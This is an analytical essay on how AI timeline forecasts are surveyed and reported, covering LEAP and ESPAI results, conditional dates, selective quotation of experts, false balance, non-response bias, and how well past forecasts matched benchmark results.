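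Epoch AI, the research group that Sevilla directs, has used the geometric mean of odds for AI timelines. This is workable for a few smooth published curves that never reach 0% or 100%, but with hundreds of survey answers it runs into the problem Adamczewski had.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in industry and policy. It also includes superforecasters and members of the public, whose answers the institute reports separately. The headline figures are mostly medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first full report, has an appendix on estimating pooled distributions, which describe a whole group's uncertainty, unlike a median of single answers.

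*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power also had central estimates in the 2030s. Averaging all these dates into one would be a mistake, because they answer different questions and the result would depend mostly on which forecasts someone chose to include.

### What does "2050, if it happens" mean?

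LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and leaving out that condition makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AGI was before 2100 and in which year they would expect it if it did arrive by then. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' medians as an 80% chance before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

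To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities:

chance by year t = chance before 2100 × chance by year t if it happens before 2100

For 2050, this gives 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so the experts' answers imply that AGI will probably not exist in 2050.

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. The post's heading leaves out the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

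The estimate of 2057 is rough, partly because it assumes a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The calculation also multiplies the medians of two separate answers, which may come from different panelists. For example, a panelist who gives AGI a 50% chance before 2100 doesn't reach an unconditional 50% until 2100, even if their conditional median is 2040, and one who gives it 40% doesn't reach 50% this century. A better method would work out each panelist's unconditional curve before pooling the curves.

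With the condition removed, the LEAP date is about 15 years later than ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, even though LEAP's milestone looks easier. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The difference in definitions can't explain the later date, but the mix of experts and LEAP's method for deciding whether AGI has arrived may each explain some of it.

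### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, rather than exactly when AI would meet this definition. This gives the question a clear way to resolve, which is useful for a milestone that people could argue about for years. But experts may take a while to agree. If an AI system met the definition in 2045 and most panelists accepted this only in 2050, the correct answer would be 2050.

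An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people can misread this kind of forecast. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's November 2025 announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. It gave a slow scenario, in which AI is useful but not transformative, a 28% chance.

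A reader corrected this the same month. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for the progress AI had made. The experts had therefore predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", not that the rapid scenario had a 23% chance of happening.

Suppose one expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, even though only the first is sure that most of the panel won't choose "rapid".

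If the rapid scenario counts as having happened when more than half of the panel chooses it, an answer of 23% is compatible with any probability of that scenario from zero to just under 46%. At the upper end, the expert sees a nearly 46% chance that barely more than half the panel will choose "rapid" and expects nobody to choose it otherwise. The 23% directly gives only the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will say "rapid". The spring 2026 question avoids this ambiguity by asking how likely it is that a majority will agree.

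## Why do a few quoted experts not represent a field?

Researchers disagree so much about advanced AI that a writer can find well-qualified people to support almost any date. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%, so there are hundreds of published researchers at each end. Quoting two or three experts is therefore a poor substitute for reporting survey dates, even though survey dates take a lot of explaining.

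Even people who answered the same question, worded the same way, disagreed widely. In 2023, one group estimated the chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years. About 15% of them put it at 4% or less, and about 15% put it at 75% or more.

Quoting one person from each profession wouldn't necessarily capture the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between computer scientists, economists, and people who work in industry or policy. Most of the disagreement is within these groups. For example, when the panel forecast how much of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI helped discover, a quarter of the experts said more than half and another quarter said less than 10%.

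### Three experts picked at random

Suppose a reporter avoids all bias by picking three names at random from a list of everyone in the field, and treats the middle one of their three forecasts as typical. This forecast falls in the lowest quarter of the field's opinion if at least two of the three experts come from that quarter. Each expert has a 1/4 chance of doing so, which makes the probability

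3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64 = 15.6%

The first term covers exactly two experts from the lowest quarter, and the second covers all three. The middle forecast is equally likely to fall in the highest quarter, so it lands outside the middle half of opinion 31% of the time. With five experts, at least three have to come from the same outer quarter, and the probability is

2 × [10 × (1/4)³ × (3/4)² + 5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵] = 212/1,024 = 20.7%

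| Experts picked at random | Middle forecast is outside the middle half of opinion | At least one outer quarter has nobody in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 31% | 72% |
| 5 | 21% | 44% |
| 7 | 14% | 26% |
| 13 | 5% | 5% |

So a reporter who asked three random researchers about full automation by 2048 would get a typical forecast below 1% or above 60% nearly a third of the time.

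More interviews solve this problem only if the reporter keeps choosing at random. Suppose instead that reporters are four times as likely to quote a researcher from the quarter with the highest forecasts as one from the rest of the field. That quarter then supplies four-sevenths of the quotations. The middle one of three quoted forecasts comes from the top quarter 61% of the time, and the middle one of 101 about 93% of the time, so a reader who collects more quotations becomes more confident in an estimate that is too high.

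### Whom reporters quote

Reporters choose some people partly because they are famous. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers. The headline names two of them, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. This is reasonable, since many readers want to know what they think. But Kurzweil is famous largely for bold predictions about technology, so choosing people for their fame tilts the list towards bold views.

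Which experts get quoted also depends on who is available. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* notes that press releases about health studies usually contain ready-made quotes from one of the researchers. A reporter who wants a second opinion has to find another expert, and chooses both whom to quote and which sentence to print. Companies and campaign groups benefit from making their experts easy to reach, while a researcher with no strong view has little reason to return a reporter's call.

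Striking views also spread further than dull ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned in a post that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030. The post got more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. Coxon may be right, but a colleague who didn't expect this would not have had that reason to resign, and few people would have shared a post expressing the colleague's view.

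AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early predictions of human-level AI reach the public more often than late ones. People who expect it within a decade worry more about it, so they write and talk about it more. Publishers are probably more interested in alarming claims. People also tend to join a field when they are optimistic about its progress, which biases surveys as well.

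Another reason is that people often don't count "not by then" as a prediction. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about whether a computer will pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. A database of AI predictions included Kurzweil's "yes" but not Kapor's "no". Predictions of a later date can also be missing when the records contain no mistakes. If ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will discuss it, and those who expect it later may not mention it.

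Some of these effects encourage very late predictions as well as very early ones. People like to state views they think others don't hold, and reporters who want two sides to a story have reason to quote both extremes.

### Company leaders and the panel

Company leaders are the clearest example of experts whose published dates differ from a wider group's. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects several of their statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In late 2024, Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

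Their later dates are only a little further away. In June 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that Altman's rivals expected this even sooner.

LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than the company leaders do. Without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, the spring 2026 medians from the Forecasting Research Institute imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, a decade after most of the leaders' dates. The milestones differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

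Working in the industry doesn't seem to explain it either. In the panel's first report, the 57 participants from industry gave forecasts much like everyone else's. That group is small, and not all of them work at the leading companies, but the result suggests that the people who speak for AI companies are unusual even within their industry. They also don't all agree with one another. Gizmodo notes that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, has called the excitement about AGI a kind of "hypnosis".

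The obvious explanation for the early dates is that a company that seems close to AGI can raise money more easily. 80,000 Hours agrees that these leaders have a reason to exaggerate, and adds that people who doubt AI's prospects rarely end up running AI companies. But it argues against dismissing the leaders, because they know more than anyone else about upcoming systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

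Recent events make it harder to dismiss the dates as salesmanship. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down when safety measures can't keep pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Amodei wanted an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels", which would be an odd request if he privately thought those levels were decades away. A slowdown could still suit a company that is already ahead. But even if Amodei is sincere, most researchers could still reject his view.

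### Collections of public predictions

Famous researchers have been giving early dates for human-level AI since the 1960s. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, lists both predictions. If such optimism was ever the general view, it did not remain so for long. Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, and judging by their answers, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

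Anyone quoting predictions of human-level AI has many to choose from. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a survey of machine learning researchers, cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions made by 2018, including surveys.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts contradicted each other considerably and that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

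The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column describing how people made their predictions, so some people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data by the kind of person who made each prediction.

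| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from very few predictions, but the differences are large. People trying to build AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to say it was 10 to 25 years away. A reporter could quote either group as "AI experts", and the forecast readers saw would depend on which group the reporter chose.

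AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar groups. The surveys typically gave dates about one decade later, and at most two. This rough comparison predates ChatGPT and didn't control for most other differences. But there are good reasons to expect such a gap. People usually agree to take a survey before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and anonymous answers don't bring anyone attention.

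Newer collections of predictions also have selection problems. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five of its 11 predictions, and only one of those had come true. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, and those with early deadlines get graded first. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so someone who quoted only from it would conclude that AI forecasters are always wrong.

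### What readers learn from one quote per side

Readers could allow for all this by treating quotes as examples and looking elsewhere for the balance of opinion. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether they do. False balance means giving two sides similar space when the experts or the evidence overwhelmingly favour one.

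In one study, 393 people each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with it. The economists mostly agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants also read one comment from an economist on each side.

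On the statements with broad agreement, people who read the comments perceived much less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages did. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments made little difference. Everyone had seen the exact percentages, and those who read the comments knew that one comment came from each side.

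Koehler found a similar but smaller effect with film reviews. In one version, some people saw only a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews, and others also read extracts from the best and worst reviews. Both groups then estimated each film's overall score out of 100. For well-reviewed films, the average estimate was 89 without the extracts and 84 with them. For mediocre films, it was about 54 either way.

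One possible explanation is that people don't discount evidence enough even when they know how it was selected. Koehler cites a 1980 experiment in which people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard. Those who knew the guard was unusually cruel still thought worse of prison guards in general.

In later experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian argument about climate change made people think there was less agreement among scientists, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. This didn't happen if people then read a statement about the weight of the evidence. This result is more encouraging than Koehler's, perhaps because a plain statement is easier to absorb than a table of percentages.

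Adding more people on the majority side of a debate may not reduce the minority's influence on viewers. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. The vaccine's opponents did about as much damage to viewers' attitudes when five supporters faced one opponent as when there were three on each side. Warning viewers beforehand about false balance did reduce the damage, at least among university students.

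Readers also seem to notice some facts about a quoted expert more than others. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave people short news articles in which someone disputed a scientist's claim. People trusted the scientist more when the critic came from a different field. But apart from a group of psychology students, they mostly ignored whether the critic had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that makes weight-loss pills. The articles mentioned the employer without explaining why it mattered. If readers treat AI stories the same way, giving Amodei's job title may not be enough to make them consider his commercial interest.

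### Why AI timelines are not like climate change

Much of the concern about false balance comes from climate reporting. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff argued that American newspapers gave a biased picture of climate science by trying to be balanced, and Maxwell Boykoff later studied British newspapers and American television news. Such criticism is easy to check because researchers have measured what climate scientists think. Koehler cites three such studies, which put support for human-caused global warming at about 97% of experts and scientific reports.

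If 97% of climate scientists agree, two picked at random will be on opposite sides only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). A news story that always quotes one from each side makes such pairs look typical. A story can correct this by saying how lopsided opinion is, or by following the science writer Boyce Rensberger's description of balance as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence" (quoted in *A dangerous balancing act*).

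In September 2025, the US president warned about taking paracetamol in pregnancy. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticizes reports that presented the warning and scientists' replies as equally valid. It praises an article in *Nature* that quoted several independent experts on the lack of evidence that the drug causes harm. Quoting several experts who agreed was reasonable in this case because the evidence supported one side.

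The same approach would be misleading for AI timelines, because there is no 97% majority to represent. Someone who gives full automation by 2048 a 1% chance isn't a denier, and neither is someone who gives it 60%. AI researchers disagree about a forecast, and nobody has the observations that would settle it. Even if 97% of them agreed on a date, that would be weaker evidence than the agreement among climate scientists, which is based on measurements of something that is already happening.

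Quoting one optimist and one sceptic is therefore less misleading about AI than about the climate. Koehler's results support this, since quotes from both sides hardly changed how much agreement people saw on statements that divided experts. Quoting such a pair still leaves out the half of researchers who are somewhere in between, and may make the field look like two camps. But the greater danger is probably a story that quotes three people who all expect AGI within five years, or three who all think it is a fantasy.

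### Picking results instead of people

Survey results can be quoted selectively in the same way. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 ESPAI results. Seven gave a date or probability for at least one of the survey's two versions of human-level AI. Six of these mentioned only HLMI, whose date was 2047, and one also mentioned FAOL, whose date was 2116.

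Seven articles is a small sample, but if the six that mentioned only one milestone had been equally likely to mention either, all six would have mentioned HLMI less than 2% of the time. There may be good reasons to choose HLMI. 80,000 Hours, for instance, argues that the question about tasks is more useful for working out when AI might speed up scientific research. But a reader who sees only 2047 can't tell that the same survey also produced a date 69 years later.

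Reports can also misstate what a number means. Gizmodo, for example, repeated the Forecasting Research Institute's early mistake of presenting the predicted 23% vote share for LEAP's rapid scenario as the chance that the scenario would happen.

### What a quotation can do that an average cannot

The best argument for quoting experts is that they can give reasons for their forecasts, which an average leaves out. In its February 2026 summary of LEAP forecasts about ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

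Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the median of 2028 leaves out the superforecasters' reasons. Many ForecastBench questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where AI has an advantage because it can use more data. Developers also enter many systems, and one respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". So some people gave an early date because they thought the test was flawed, not because they were impressed by AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in playing down AI's success, but a few quotes do show reasons that the median can't.

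A quotation can also draw attention to a minority that deserves to be heard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. Nobody should board it just because the other 70% disagree. But this argument depends on how many experts are worried, and if a reporter quotes one worried engineer, passengers can't tell whether 30% of engineers share the worry or only one in 10,000.

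To quote an expert's forecast honestly, a writer should therefore say how they chose the expert and, if anyone has measured it, where the expert's view falls within the field. The writer should also specify the event, the probability the expert gives it by the stated date, and when the expert made the forecast. Without a probability, "AGI by 2030" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If the expert has a financial or campaigning interest, the writer should state it explicitly rather than just give a job title.

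The speaker's own doubts belong there too. About half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement between them. Admitting doubt may even help the speaker. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* describes an experiment in which readers found cancer researchers more reliable when the researchers pointed out the limits of their own work. When an outside expert raised the doubts instead, readers trusted both the researchers and the journalist less.

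A reporter could cover all of this in a few sentences, for example: "Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He did not say how likely he thought this was. We quote him because he runs a leading AI company, not because his view is typical. In a 2023 survey, a quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%."

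## Does a survey of the field do better?

A survey doesn't depend on a reporter's choice of experts, but it can still mislead. The people who answer may think differently from those who don't, and the field's typical view may be a bad forecast even if the survey measures it perfectly. Judging by the forecasts that people can now check, the inaccuracy of the typical view is probably the bigger problem, although critics of AI surveys have mostly worried about who answers.

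### Who counts as an expert?

AI Impacts tries to reach everyone who recently published in the conferences and journals chosen for ESPAI. It used two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, which gave it about 20,000 people to contact. Authors from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, according to Grace and colleagues, so the list of venues doesn't seem to matter much.

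A fixed rule like this prevents anyone from picking respondents for their views. But publishing AI research shows only one kind of expertise. Someone who forecasts when machines will be able to do every job also needs to know something about jobs outside AI research. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents may lack general forecasting skills.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead chose LEAP's experts by looking for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes lists of much-cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. Twelve panelists had been among *TIME* magazine's 100 most influential people in AI. Choosing prominent people brings back some of the bias towards fame that affects which experts are quoted, although few of the panelists are household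 names.

| Group | People on the institute's lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The full panel of 339 experts also includes people whom other panelists recommended. The institute gives the four groups equal weight in its headline figures. Other weights would change these figures little, because the groups' forecasts are so similar.

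The AI 2025 survey had no list of experts to sample from, and AI Digest found most of the forecasters through its posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% of all the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Their median therefore isn't a reliable measure of what AI researchers think, though it could still be a good forecast.

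### Who answers?

In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Critics say the other 85% may well have different views. In the worst case, this could make the results almost meaningless. If half of the respondents expect human-level AI before some date, anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% of all the researchers contacted could expect it, depending on the nonrespondents' views.

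Those limits are far too pessimistic, since they require every non-respondent to be on the same side. But a moderate bias could still matter. Suppose a third of the field expects AI early, and these researchers are twice as likely to reply as the rest, with response rates of 22.5% and 11.25%. The overall response rate is then 15%, and half of the respondents expect AI early. The survey's median would be a date that two-thirds of the field considers too early.

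Older surveys show some evidence of this kind of bias. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that people who answered the first ESPAI survey, in 2016, had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't. Both characteristics were associated with more optimistic views of how soon human-level AI would arrive. An earlier survey, by Müller and Bostrom, got more replies from people working on the theory of AI, who were more worried about its effects.

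Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. Hamilton analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers in 2025, got 4%. Grace adds that they chose their population in a way that outsiders can't check, and apparently left out 20% of the completed answers. But Grace is comparing a rival's survey with ESPAI, and even if ESPAI is the better survey, it may not be representative.

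The more important part of Grace's reply is about why people answered the survey. AI Impacts offered people about $50 each and sent many reminders, which should attract people without strong feelings about the subject. It also kept the invitation vague; the 2023 version gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. So people who disliked the questions can't have distorted the results much by giving up partway through. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left before answering any.

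### Which checks help with dates?

Much of the argument over non-response has been about ESPAI's estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, which has a median of at least 5%. Grace's best evidence on that figure comes from a question AI Impacts asked about how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median risk was also 5%. People who had barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it, so worried volunteers can't explain the result.

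This check doesn't cover timelines. People who have thought little about AI's social impacts might give the same risk as everyone else but a much later date, or an earlier one. Grace also found that the median risk was at least 5% among people who had studied in the United States, Europe or Asia. That finding was meant to show that the organisers' reputation hadn't skewed who responded, but it doesn't cover timelines either.

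The vague invitation also does more to limit self-selection on the questions about risk than on those about dates. Researchers didn't know from the invitation that the survey would ask about extinction, but they did know it was about AI progress. Those who find progress fast and exciting may be more likely to respond than those who think the subject is hype. Payments and the low dropout rate help with both kinds of question.

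The best evidence on whether nonresponse biases ESPAI's dates comes from comparing the backgrounds of people who answered with those of people who didn't. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Their underrepresentation therefore makes ESPAI's dates slightly too late, while most critics fear that the dates are too early.

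The effect is probably small. If these researchers made up 40% of the people contacted, they would be about 34% of the respondents. Even if they rated a milestone 20 percentage points more likely than everyone else did, correcting the shares would raise the arithmetic mean by only about 1.3 points. Women also responded at only about 66% of the average rate, but they were only around a tenth of the people contacted. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, which matters more for the questions about risk.

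LEAP has larger differences of this kind. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of leading AI companies were 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, using a standard method called raking. This lowered the share of people with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the company employees' share to 16%, but did not meaningfully change the main results.

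But weighting can only correct for characteristics that someone has measured. If the company employees who joined LEAP are more sceptical than their colleagues, counting each of them twice gives more weight to unusually sceptical employees. The surveys' organisers know roughly where the people who didn't take part work or studied, but not when those people expect human-level AI.

A better test would be to choose a few hundred non-respondents at random, ask them a single question about timelines, and pay enough that nearly all of them answer. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to treat ESPAI as a fair but imperfect picture of conference authors. Changing the wording of its questions moves the forecast dates by decades, and none of the measured differences in response rates seems likely to move them that much.

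### A fair picture can be a poor forecast

If every AI researcher answered a survey, it would have no sampling error, but the researchers could still be wrong. In the last two years, several groups' forecasts of AI progress have been too low.

In late 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score an AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

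The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points and 33% means five correct answers. When the panelists were asked, the leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, which was still clearly too low.

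The panel did similarly on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, the median forecasts for the longest time horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

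That left more than seven months for the record to rise. In October, Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a forecast of 6 hours seemed on track. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had made that forecast and had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the article is partly a defence of an earlier position. But it also lists Todd's own wrong forecasts, most of which were too low.

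The largest benchmark miss was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd puts the best score in September 2026 at 94%.

### One year, with every answer in

The AI 2025 survey is a better test in one respect, because all of its forecasts were for the end of 2025 and nearly all of them can now be checked. The forecasters answered around the start of that year. The table gives their median forecasts and the results from Epoch AI.

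| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
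| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' record is respectable, and their errors went in both directions. They were very close on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They would have guessed too low even with the correct starting figure, which gives $19.2 billion when tripled.

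The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of three dangers from its models. The medians were 60% for computer attacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50% every time. But three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

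The group was recruited largely through social media, but people who choose to enter a forecasting contest probably follow benchmark scores closely, and that may be enough to predict them a year ahead. The group's early dates for human-level AI don't explain why it did so well, since the AI Futures Project found that members with later dates did about as well.

This group and LEAP didn't answer the same questions at the same time, so the results don show that one is better than the other. They do show that a group can forecast well without representing any particular population. A careful sample of a whole field can also be inaccurate, because it will reproduce whatever mistakes the field makes.

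A good record on other subjects doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI either. According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts did. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had only narrowly beaten chance in a tournament on AI progress and had done worse than it usually did on similar types of question. Most of those forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

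### Milestones that have already passed

ESPAI's respondents also estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. The pooled forecast gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded AI labs could, in less than a year, develop AI that does the task if it chose to.

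Some of these forecasts look reasonable. For example, the pooled forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. By the end of 2025, AI systems were scoring above human experts on RE-Bench, which includes a task of that kind. It is not very surprising for an event to happen two or three years before its 50% date.

The December 2024 survey's forecast for mathematics, by contrast, was much too late. Its median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to Todd, but AI did this in 2026.

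Forecasts for the easier tasks are hard to score because of how the answers were pooled. AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 survey on the list, whether or not AI could already do it. But the gamma curves used to pool the answers start at the date of the survey, so even a task that AI mastered years ago gets a 50% date in the future. This makes the pooled forecast look too late even if most respondents know that AI can already do the task.

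Respondents have not always revised their forecasts in the same direction. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023 than in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier by a year on average, but they moved later for 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. Between 18 August and 15 September that year, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another.

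| Deadline | Lowest quarter of experts, at most | Median expert | Highest quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. He had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it in a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down.

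Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored this statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from having anything serious to say about these problems. Others pointed to how slowly people had solved the problems, or doubted that current AI systems could produce the new ideas required.

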